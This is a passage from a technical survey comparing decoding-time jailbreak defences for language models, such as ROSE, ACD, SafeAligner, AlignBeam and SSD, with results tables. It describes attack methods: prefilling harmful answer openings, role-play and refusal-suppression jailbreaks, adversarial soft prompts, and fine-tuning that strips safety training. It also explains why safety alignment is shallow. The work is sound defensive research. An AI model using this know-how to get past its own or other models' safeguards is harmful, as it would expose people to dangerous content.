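Zhong and colleagues compared four reverse prompts on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model from 2023. The null version has no system prompt. The random version describes a juggler in nonsense terms. The replaced version swaps the key words of the safety prompt for their opposites, and the manual version is a fluent rewrite that instructs the model to obey without moral or legal limits. Both tests in the table use multiple-choice questions about safe or responsible behaviour, and the scores are percentages of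 correct answers.

| Reverse prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Null | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Random | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| Replaced | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Manual | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 63.6 |

The manual prompt did best, but on CValues it improved the score by 3.7 points and the nonsense prompt still improved it by 2.9. Much of the manual prompt's gain seems to come from amplifying the safety prompt's effect relative to any alternative, more than from opposing harmful content in particular. The null prompt lowered both SafetyBench scores, so subtracting the unprompted model's predictions is not a safe default.

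The gains were larger when the model had to write an answer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the share of safe answers to DangerousQA, a set of 200 plainly harmful questions, rose from 69% to 76.5% on Alpaca-7B and from 71.5% to 85% on Alpaca-13B. Reverse prompts that did more damage when used alone gave larger gains when subtracted. All eight rewordings of the manual prompt beat ordinary decoding on Vicuna-7B, so the exact phrasing does not seem to matter much.

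Alpaca-7B's general ability did not suffer, as its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the reverse prompt also produces poor answers to ordinary questions, so contrasting against it improves those answers as well. This is plausible because the manual prompt also includes instructions to give unhelpful and dishonest answers.

There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Zhong and colleagues put one widely used jailbreak prompt before the test questions and had ChatGPT compare the answers of two safety-trained models with and without ROSE. ChatGPT chose the ROSE answers more often, but a win rate does not measure how many attacks still succeeded. Zhong and colleagues also tested contrastive decoding as a safety method, using a 1.1-billion-parameter amateur, and ROSE beat it on all three benchmarks. This is unsurprising because a small model trained on the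 same data is mainly less capable rather than more harmful.

An implementation should require each token to have a minimum probability under the safety prompt. The published algorithm picks the highest score from the whole vocabulary, and a token can score highly just because the reverse prompt makes it extremely unlikely. At α = 0.5, a token's score is proportional to its probability under the safety prompt divided by the square root of its probability under the reverse prompt. A token with a probability of 0.1% under the safety prompt and one in a hundred million under the reverse prompt would therefore beat "Sorry" with 60% and 10%. Such tokens are probably rare, but the minimum excludes them, much as the sample space does in SafeDecoding.

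ROSE suits developers who can access the model's logits but cannot fine-tune it, or who want a quick baseline before training an expert. It requires a second pass through the model for every token of the answer.

### Optimising the two prompts

If a more damaging reverse prompt works better, a developer can search for one instead of writing it by hand. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD), by Zhao and colleagues, searches for the prompts on both sides of the contrast. It keeps ROSE's formula but replaces the written prompts with soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors fed directly into the model's input layer that need not correspond to words.

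The training data come from 200 instructions that ChatGPT wrote, half of them harmful. An uncensored Llama 2 model answered each under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt, which gave 600 pairs, and ChatGPT labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The "safeguarding" prompt then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}\bigl[\log P(y_t)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\bigl[\log(1 - P(y_t))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\bigl[\log P(y_t)\bigr]$$

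where $y_t$ is the next token of the recorded answer. The first term makes refusals of harmful requests more likely, and the second makes harmful answers less likely. The third preserves the answers to harmless requests, which have no counterpart in the 72 refusals that train SafeDecoding's expert. The "adversarial" prompt swaps the first two sets, so that the model learns to answer everything. Training takes less than three minutes per model and leaves the weights alone.

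Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks and used ChatGPT to judge the answers. With a written safety prompt alone, 71.4% of answers were harmless on average. Subtracting a pass with a written opposite prompt raised this to 84.4%, and ACD raised it to 92.4%. The weakest models gained the most. Llama-2-uncensored went from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna-13B went from 92.2% to 97.2%. Vicuna-13B did slightly better (97.6%) when the subtracted pass had no prompt.

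They also swapped the prompts on each side of the contrast. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers from Llama-2-uncensored.

| Prompt on the safe side | Prompt subtracted | AdvBench | Malicious Instruct | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safe | no contrast | 52 | 51 | 36 |
| Written safe | written opposite | 72 | 81 | 94 |
| Written safe | adversarial | 82 | 82 | 87 |
| Safeguarding | none | 92 | 78 | 68 |
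| Safeguarding | written opposite | 91 | 84 | 89 |
| Safeguarding | adversarial | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| None | adversarial | 18 | 19 | 15 |

The last row, which matters most for design, shows that without a safety prompt on the safe side, more than 80% of the answers were still harmful even after subtracting a strongly harmful distribution. A contrast can amplify a preference for refusal, but here it could not create one that the safe side lacked. Work on the safe side should therefore come first.

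ACD was tested against two jailbreak prompts on Mistral-7B-Instruct. It raised the share of harmless answers from 21% to 75% under AIM, a role-play attack, and from 44% to 96% under Refusal Suppression, which forbids the usual refusal phrases. A quarter of the AIM attempts still produced a harmful answer, even though AIM is an old, static attack. ACD changed ordinary answers little on the two Llama models, but it lowered Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 92% to 85%.

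ACD makes most sense for a poorly aligned model whose weights the developer can run but does not want to change. On a well-aligned model, the written or null prompts did almost as well without training. The developer should also keep the adversarial prompt private because Zhao and colleagues describe it as a jailbreak at the input-vector level, although an outsider who can only submit text could not use it directly.

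### A safe and a risky helper model

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, return to the three models of DExperts, but apply the correction to probabilities. They fine-tune a "sentinel" on safe responses to harmful requests and an "intruder" on harmful responses to the same requests. With $p$ for the original model and $p_S$ and $p_I$ for the helpers, each token gets the value

$$P(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_S(x) - p_I(x)\bigr)$$

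The intruder helps when an attack partly works on the sentinel. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 85% and "Sorry" 1%, the sentinel gives them 50% and 40%, and the intruder gives them 95% and 1%. At α = 0.6, "Sure" scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.95) = 0.07 and "Sorry" scores 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.24. "Sorry" scores higher even though both the original and the sentinel give "Sure" more probability. When the sentinel and the intruder give each token the same probability, their difference is zero and the original's ranking doesn't change.

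The formula ends in a softmax over these values, which makes it poorly suited to random sampling, although Huang and colleagues present the softmax as a way to suit different sampling methods. It flattens the distribution even more than it would in SafeDecoding, because it covers the whole vocabulary rather than a handful of candidates. Among 100,000 tokens, the best one would have a probability of about 0.003%. The tests used greedy decoding, which avoids this problem, but clipping is again the better choice for sampling.

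For the training data, Huang and colleagues collected 1,171 harmful requests. GPT-4 wrote the safe responses, a Llama 3 model with its safety training removed wrote the harmful ones, and six people filtered the results down to 628 requests. Because GPT-4 writes the refusals, the method also works for an original model that seldom refuses. The drawback is that the refusals use GPT-4's wording instead of the original model's, which Xu and colleagues advise against for SafeDecoding. SafeAligner has no sample space that mismatched wording could disrupt, but it could still promote openings that the original model would not have used.

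They tested five kinds of attack with 50 prompts each: jailbreak templates, DeepInception, translation into nine languages, ciphers and AutoDAN. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe), so higher is better, unlike with the harmful score. Self-Reminder, a simple defence in the table, adds text before and after the request that tells the model to answer responsibly.

| Original model | No defence | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding | SafeAligner |
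|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.37 | 5.00 | 4.79 | 4.92 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1.83 | 2.14 | 2.39 | 4.24 |
| Phi-3-small | 3.15 | 4.08 | 4.02 | 4.82 |

On Llama 3, a defence consisting of a few sentences of text beat every other defence. On Qwen under AutoDAN, SafeAligner scored 4.92, while SafeDecoding scored 1.17, about the same as no defence. SafeAligner's risky helper, the intruder, may not be the reason for this gap, because SafeAligner also applies its formula at every position, not just the first two, and its sentinel was trained on 628 refusals instead of at most 72. A fair test of the intruder would keep both of these fixed and remove only the subtraction.

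On ordinary MT-Bench questions, the average score on a scale of 1 to 5 went from 4.24 to 4.26 for Llama 3, from 3.79 to 3.76 for Qwen and from 4.21 to 4.02 for Phi-3. Using the sentinel alone reduced quality by 30% to 46% across four sizes of Qwen, so the blend avoids most of that loss. Raising α made answers safer but less useful, and smaller models lost quality at lower values of α. Huang and colleagues recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6.

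The helpers can be much smaller than the model they protect. Sentinel and intruder models of 0.5 billion parameters each raised safety scores by more than 25% on Qwen models of four sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. For the largest, the two helpers add about a seventh to the parameters the server must hold. All the models must share a vocabulary, so the approach suits a developer who serves several sizes from one model family. That developer also has to store a model built to give harmful answers. For open models the added risk is modest, since about 100 harmful examples can remove the safety training anyway.

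### The same model without the question

In *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use one model and no opposing prompt. At each step, the model produces one next-token distribution from the user's prompt and the answer so far, and a second from the answer alone, placed after the word "Assistant:". They call the second prediction self-evaluation, but the model only continues the answer without seeing the attack that led to it.

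A prediction made without the question is useless for ordinary answers, so the method needs to know when to use it. The signal is the number of tokens $S$ that top-p decoding would keep. Liu and colleagues argue that an attack sets helpfulness against harmlessness, so that both compliant and refusing tokens become plausible and the list grows. They divide $S$ by $S_t$, the largest count they see on harmless prompts, and call the result the Competitive Index, $I = S/S_t$. A value above 1 suggests an attack. The two sets of logits then mix as follows:

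$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,z_{\text{prompt}} + c\,z_{\text{answer}}, \qquad c = \sigma\bigl(S_t\,(I_{\text{prompt}} - I_{\text{answer}} - B)\bigr)$$

$B$ is a constant that sets how readily the method intervenes, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since $S_t \times I$ is $S$, the weight depends on the raw difference between two token counts. The weight $c$ is 99.3% at five tokens above the balance point and 0.7% at five below, so in practice the mixture behaves like a switch. The mixture operates for the first 30 tokens.

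The index can miss an attack that makes the model confident. In the GCG example on Vicuna, top-p decoding keeps only two tokens, so the index would be low even though the attack had worked. Liu and colleagues found that under AutoDAN, 83% of the index values on Vicuna were more than twice the threshold, compared with 16% on Llama 3 and 1% on Gemma.

The table gives attack success rates, converted from the rejection rates they report, without and with the defence.

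| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | Refusal Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.5% → 7.5% | 56.5% → 20.5% | 46% → 9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 40% → 6.4% | 54.5% → 23.7% | 56.4% → 30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.7% → 15% | 26% → 10% | 6% → 5.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 38% → 20% | 78% → 66% | 8% → 6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 34% → 14% | 60% → 24% | 11% → 11% |

The index almost never rose for Gemma under AutoDAN, and the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Llama 3 improved more than its index would suggest, so the index does not fully explain the results. The true success rates may be higher than reported, because Liu and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a long list. The list includes "illegal", "As an" and "secure channel", all of which can occur in a harmful answer.

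Refusals of harmless requests barely changed on most models, but on Guanaco they rose from 2% to 8% for one of the three test sets. The method needs no training, only a set of harmless prompts to determine $S_t$. Before adopting it, a developer should check that known attacks raise the index on their model, because otherwise the switch stays off.

### Borrowing safety from another model family

All the methods so far assume that the models share a vocabulary and that at least one of the contrasted models or prompts still leads to refusals. But fine-tuning a model for a profession can stop it from refusing, and the nearest well-aligned model may have a different vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) address this case with AlignBeam, which protects medical, financial and mathematical models with a small general chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The chat model, which they call the anchor,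 takes the place of the expert.

The translation between vocabularies goes through text:

1. The method takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens and turns each into a string.
2. It splits each string into tokens with the specialist's own vocabulary.
3. If the result is a single token, that token gets the value $\alpha\,p_{\text{anchor}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{specialist}}$. If it takes several, the default version drops the string.
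4. The remaining values, divided by their total, form the new distribution.

If the anchor has one token for "apologize" but the specialist splits the word into two, the default version drops that candidate. It keeps "Sorry" if the word is a single token in both vocabularies. When the two models come from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens have no match. Another version keeps the first piece of each unmatched string, which steers the answer away from harm but does not always produce a standard refusal.

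Candidate tokens come only from the anchor's top 50, so a technical term that the anchor ranks lower cannot appear while the two distributions are being mixed, no matter how high a probability the specialist assigns it. The formula is SafeDecoding's with α = 0.5, which simply averages the two distributions, so it does not amplify the anchor's tendency to refuse.

AlignBeam also searches over several candidate answers. It starts one answer from each of the K best first tokens (three by default) and extends each with the mixed distribution up to the sixth token. The specialist then finishes every answer alone. A small language model rates each finished answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest. The table shows how often five models refused before and after, as measured by refusal phrases.

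| Model | HarmBench, standard | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama-3-8B | 16.8% → 78.4% | 40.2% → 91.7% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 23.4% → 79.6% | 29.6% → 94.8% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.2% → 80.6% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 15.0% → 79.6% | 17.5% → 94.4% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.7% → 80.8% | 91.9% → 95.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

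AlignBeam greatly increased refusals on HarmBench's standard set and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests stated openly. On WildJailbreak, which wraps requests in jailbreak text, refusals rose by only 1.5 points on average, to 21%, and fell for the finance model. AlignBeam restores the refusals that fine-tuning removed, but on these figures it is hardly a defence against jailbreaks. The anchor is a likely reason, because averaging adds nothing if the jailbreak also works on a 3-billion-parameter chat model.

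Chawla and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, which starts every answer with a fixed prefix. With this defence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% of HarmBench requests and 97.7% of AdvBench requests, slightly more than with AlignBeam. It also refused 23.7% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 22.3% with AlignBeam and 11% with no defence. So an untuned base model can get most of the benefit without an anchor.

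The search contributes a good deal of AlignBeam's effect. With an unaligned anchor of the same size, the system still refused roughly 25% to 52% of harmful requests, and aligning the anchor added about 25 points. The judge's contribution is less clear. In one test, removing it left refusals of harmful requests the same or slightly higher and increased refusals on XSTest by 6.4 points. But Chawla and colleagues also report that the version with one candidate and no judge achieves only about 80% of the safety gain. That version roughly doubles the computation, whereas using three candidates multiplies it by about five, so one candidate is the better starting point for developers.

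AlignBeam is the obvious candidate when a specialized model no longer refuses harmful requests and no safe model shares its vocabulary. If a safe model does share its vocabulary, AlignBeam's text translation is unnecessary. However, AlignBeam still beat Proxy Tuning and a form of contrastive decoding on five of six harmful benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, which shares the safe anchor model's vocabulary.

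### Distance from the model before safety training

A chat model differs from its base model partly because of safety training, so a developer might try to amplify the difference by favouring tokens that are more likely under the chat model than under the base model. This would also amplify the stylistic changes that Lin and colleagues counted. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies a related idea to whole answers instead of tokens.

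They study deliberative alignment, in which a strong reasoning model writes out its reasoning about safety rules and a weaker model learns to imitate it. The trained models still gave harmful answers, but in many of these cases more than half of eight sampled answers to the same request were safe. The task is then to pick a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang compare the trained model with the same model before this training, and measure how far apart the two are over a given prompt and answer of $L$ tokens:

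$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\bigr)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Unsafe answers had a lower divergence on average, meaning that the trained model behaved more like its earlier version when it produced them. The system therefore generates eight answers and keeps the one with the highest divergence. An alternative compares the two models' internal activations at the last token and keeps the answer whose activations are least similar.

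The study calls the earlier model the "base model", but all six of its student models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were already instruction-tuned, which makes them chat models in this report's terms. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one further round of safety training and does not test a contrast with a pretrained base model.

The table gives average percentage reductions relative to a single sampled answer, so negative numbers are increases. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are sets of attacks or harmful requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

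| How the answer is chosen | ASR cut, DAN | ASR cut, WildJailbreak | ASR cut, StrongREJECT | Accuracy lost, GSM8K | Accuracy lost, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| By perplexity | −26.2% | −31.8% | −8.0% | −5.1% | −1.7% |
| Highest divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Least similar activations, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

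Choosing by divergence, the version closest to a contrast of token probabilities, made the model modestly safer but lowered its accuracy by about a third. Pathmanathan and Huang say that it brings no substantial improvement because it averages over all tokens, when only some decide whether an answer is safe and the rest add noise. Accuracy may have fallen because the measure does not distinguish careful refusals from odd answers, since both can differ greatly from what the earlier model would usually write.

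Comparing activations worked better and reduced accuracy less, but it requires access to the model's internal layers, and it involves generating eight complete answers and running each through both models. It suits offline work, such as producing safe training data, more than a chat service. It also doesn't prevent harm when all eight answers are harmful, since it can only choose among answers the trained model has already generated.

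## Choosing how much of the answer to protect

SafeDecoding protects only the first two tokens of an answer. AlignBeam protects six, Alignment-Enhanced Decoding protects 30, and ROSE and SafeAligner protect the whole answer. Protecting only a few tokens takes little compute and has little effect on ordinary answers. But it works only if an answer that opens with a refusal remains a refusal and the attacker cannot skip the opening, and neither condition always holds.

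### Why SafeDecoding stops after two tokens

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for not applying the formula at every position. First, it would take more computation. For a 200-token answer, a window of two tokens adds two expert steps to the original model's 200, plus one extra reading of the prompt, while a window over the whole answer adds 200 steps. Second, the expert refuses too many harmless requests, and each protected position is another point where its refusal can override the original model's choice.

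The argument for protecting only a short window at the start of the answer comes from the attack of Zou and colleagues, which needs only an affirmative opening to succeed. If the first words usually determine whether an attack works, protecting them should usually be enough to stop it.

The ablation on Vicuna supports this, since the attack success rate and the harmful score levelled off from m = 2. A window of one token probably does less because the original model then chooses between "I can" and "I cannot" without the defence.

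However, the ablation is a weak test of windows longer than two tokens. At m = 2, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception each succeeded against Vicuna at most 4% of the time, so a longer window could have lowered those rates only slightly. Testing a model on which SafeDecoding works less well, such as Guanaco, would have been more informative.

### Shallow safety alignment

The opening of an answer matters partly because of how developers train chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the term "shallow safety alignment" for the problem that safety training changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

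On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To see how much these phrases matter, researchers gave base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
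|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These base models had no safety training, yet starting their answers with a few words of refusal made them nearly as safe as their chat versions. In ordinary text, a phrase like "I apologize, but I cannot" is rarely followed by the thing refused, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening phrases more likely and changing little else.

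To check whether real chat models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 whose safety training had been undone. At each position k of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they compared the predictions of the chat model and its base model, given the harmful text so far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr)$$

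For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer's first token a probability of 90% and the rest 80%, so the full answer has a probability of 72%. If safety training cuts the first token's probability to 0.1% and leaves the rest unchanged, the full answer's probability drops to 0.08%, and the model looks safe in testing. But anyone who can supply the first token still has an 80% chance of getting the rest.

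Qi and colleagues explain why safety training tends to change only the opening of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to the model's own answers. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would write after a harmful opening.

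### What happens when someone else writes the opening

Qi and colleagues tested this weakness directly by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of the recorded harmful answers and letting the model continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero without prefilling to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. About three quarters of the rise came from the first five tokens.

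The risk from prefilling depends on the interface. People who run an open model themselves can prefill whatever they like, but they can also switch off a decoding-time defence. A hosted model is at risk if users can write the start of the answer, which Anthropic's interface for Claude allowed when the study appeared in 2024. Sampling can also produce a harmful opening by chance. In the same study, varying the temperature and other sampling settings produced harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests.

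The concentration of safety in the first few tokens favours a short window when the attacker doesn't skip the opening of the response. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest, the rate reached only 4.6%.

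### Refusals that turn into answers

A defended model can also begin with a refusal and then comply, as happened in 31 of 250 SafeDecoding responses (12.4%). Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, but that is a high rate for a safety defence.

The SafeDecoding paper gives the example of Guanaco under the DeepInception attack. The model apologised and said it could not write the nested story the prompt asked for, but then offered a general overview and began to describe the story's first layer. SafeDecoding was applied only to the first two tokens, so it was no longer running when the model began to comply.

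The usual attack success rate misses this failure because it counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I am sorry". For Guanaco under DeepInception, the attack success rate with SafeDecoding was 2%, but the average harmful score was 2.54. If the other 98% of answers had been clean refusals with a score of 1, the average could not have exceeded 1.08. Many of the answers counted as refusals must therefore have contained something GPT-4 considered harmful. A developer choosing m needs a judge that reads the whole answer.

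The base-model table suggests that a modestly longer window would help. About 14% of answers were still harmful after "I apologize", compared with 1% to 2% after "I apologize, but I cannot". A two-token window may end partway through the shorter phrase, while six to eight tokens would usually cover a complete refusal clause with little extra computation. The table measures base models without a jailbreak prompt, so the gain on an attacked chat model could be smaller. Each extra position also adds a risk that the expert will disturb a harmless answer.

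### Training a model to recover

A longer window helps only if the expert still favours a refusal after harmful text has appeared. SafeDecoding trains the expert on at most 72 examples, all of which refuse from the first token, so the training doesn't teach it to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues built training examples for this situation. Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of them k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. An example may break off partway through a list of instructions and continue with an apology, which teaches the model to stop a harmful answer at any point. They mixed 256 such examples with ordinary instructions and the original model's answers to them, to change the model's normal behaviour as little as possible.

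The retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 3.4% of cases after 20 prefilled tokens, down from 56.1%, and in 4.5% after 40. The study describes a model that can recover this way as having deep safety alignment. The retrained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Retraining a large model is expensive, so *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) applies the recovery training to a small model and uses that model as the expert for a larger one. In the main tests, the expert is the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and the original models are Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. The two models must share a vocabulary but need not belong to the same family.

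They first tried putting the small model, TinyLlama, into SafeDecoding's formula in place of the usual expert. With a high contrast strength α, answers to school mathematics problems got much worse, because TinyLlama is poor at mathematics. With a low α, the original model did not gain the ability to recover. No single value preserved the mathematics and also gave the model this ability, so their method, SSD, switches between two ways of choosing tokens.

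SSD borrows its structure from speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up large models. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token. SSD works as follows:

1. The small model drafts three tokens, one after another.
2. The large model reads the draft and computes its own distribution at each of the three positions.
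3. At each position, the system builds a sample space, applies SafeDecoding's formula and picks the token with the highest value. If this is the drafted token, the system moves to the next position. If not, it keeps its own choice, discards the rest of the draft and returns to step 1.
4. After every seven tokens, the system calculates how many of them were drafted tokens that survived the check. This share, the match ratio, decides how it builds the sample space for the next seven.

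For the i-th group of b tokens, the match ratio is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{n=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} I(n)$$

where $I(n)$ is 1 if token n came from the draft and 0 otherwise, and b = 7. On an ordinary request, the two models should mostly agree. On an attack that fools the large model, the small one should keep trying to refuse, and the ratio should fall. Wang and colleagues found clearly different average ratios for mathematics problems and for prefilled harmful requests, most of all near the start of the answer.

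However, a low ratio can occur because the small model isn't capable enough to answer well, as might happen on a harder technical question. The measure does not distinguish disagreement about safety from disagreement about content.

A high ratio leads to the intersection scheme, which favours usefulness, and a low ratio to the union scheme, which favours safety.

| | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|
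| Sample space | Tokens that both models rank highly, at least ten | The top ten of each model, combined |
| α for Llama-2-Chat | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| α for Vicuna | 0.45 | 2 |

If none of the large model's few best tokens appears in the shared list, the intersection scheme falls back on the large model's own top ten. This keeps a weak expert from excluding a good answer.

In the SSD paper's appendix pseudocode, a low match ratio leads to the intersection scheme, but in the main text and diagram it leads to the union scheme, the only one that fits the method's purpose. A developer who builds SSD from the paper should check that line of the pseudocode against the released code.

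### How an intersection loses the refusal

At the start of an answer, SafeDecoding's sample space usually includes some refusal tokens. In the middle of a harmful answer, the original model may rank refusal tokens far lower. The search for shared tokens then finds enough ordinary words and stops before it reaches one.

The next table uses invented numbers for a token position after a prefilled harmful opening. The sample space needs three tokens instead of ten, to keep the table short. The token "I" would begin a refusal, and the original model ranks it 300th.

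| Token | Original | Small model | In the intersection | In the union | Value at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50% | 10% | yes | yes | 0.18 |
| a | 20% | 6% | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| some | 15% | 4% | yes | yes | 0.06 |
| I | 0.001% | 70% | no | yes | 0.56 |

The intersection search ends at k = 4, with "the", "a" and "some" as the shared tokens. Because "I" is not among them, no contrast strength can produce a refusal, even though the small model gives "I" a probability of 70%. The union includes "I", which has the highest score by a wide margin at α = 0.8.

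Both the wider candidate list and the stronger contrast matter. At the intersection scheme's α of 0.3, "I" would score 0.21 and "the" 0.38, so the model would continue the harmful answer even if "I" were a candidate.

### Where the switch leaves gaps

SSD always starts in the intersection scheme and first checks the match ratio after seven tokens. Until then, its correction is much weaker than SafeDecoding's. At α = 0.45, the condition for a refusal to win requires the expert's margin for refusal to exceed 1.22 times the original model's margin for compliance. In the GCG example on Vicuna, "Sure" leads "I" by 74 points, so SSD's small expert model would have to put "I" ahead by more than 90. SafeDecoding at α = 3 would pick "I" even if its expert put "Sure" ahead by 48 points.

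This may help explain why SSD stops fewer GCG and PAIR attacks on Vicuna than SafeDecoding does. Wang and colleagues suggest a different cause, the difference in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna. A simple test of the first explanation would be to use a high α for the first two tokens and SSD afterwards.

The defense has a second gap later in the answer. The threshold for the match ratio starts at 0.6, so at least five of the first seven tokens must match for the system to stay in the intersection scheme. Because the two models grow more alike as an answer gets longer, the system lowers the threshold by 0.1 after every check that leaves the scheme unchanged. The required number of matches falls to four, three, three, two, one and, at the seventh check (token 49), zero. The switch would therefore do almost nothing to stop an answer that stays harmless for 50 tokens and then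 turns harmful. The prefilling tests do not cover this case because they all start with harmful text.

### The prefilling test

Wang and colleagues prefilled responses with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had collected. They used Qwen-max, a large model from Alibaba, to judge the results. "Retrained" in the table means the original model after recovery training, used without a second model at decoding time.

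| Original model | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 33.03% | 34.24% | 34.55% |
| | SafeDecoding | 33.94% | 34.55% | 33.33% |
| | Retrained | 1.20% | 4.50% | 10.00% |
| | SSD | 3.64% | 5.76% | 9.70% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | None | 25.15% | 32.42% | 27.88% |
| | SafeDecoding | 25.15% | 30.61% | 30.30% |
| | SSD | 3.33% | 5.45% | 8.18% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.18% | 68.79% | 65.76% |
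| | SafeDecoding | 64.55% | 68.79% | 65.15% |
| | Retrained | 20.61% | 26.67% | 25.45% |
| | SSD | 10.91% | 10.30% | 14.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 46.73% | 49.84% | 50.16% |
| | Retrained | 0.91% | 1.52% | 2.42% |
| | SSD | 2.52% | 5.85% | 4.67% |

SafeDecoding made practically no difference. On the smaller Llama 2 model with a 20-token prefix, 34.55% of the 330 requests got harmful answers with SafeDecoding and 34.24% without a defence, which is a difference of one answer. SSD cut the number of harmful answers from 113 to 19 on that model and from 227 to 34 on Vicuna. Qi and colleagues measured a much higher rate, 56.1%, for the same undefended model and prefix length, but the studies used different judges, so only comparisons within one table are reliable.

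The two-token window is only one possible reason for SafeDecoding's failure. SSD also uses an expert with recovery training and can bring in refusal tokens that the original model ranks low. Raising m, the window length, might change nothing, because SafeDecoding's expert was never trained on refusals in the middle of an answer. None of these studies tested SafeDecoding with a recovery-trained expert and windows of different lengths, which would show how much the training and the window length each contribute.

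Recovery training of the original model protected Llama 3.1 better than SSD did but protected Vicuna less well, so a small expert does not always give weaker protection. Recovery training also removed most of Llama 3.1's ability in school mathematics, which is a good reason to leave the large model's weights unchanged.

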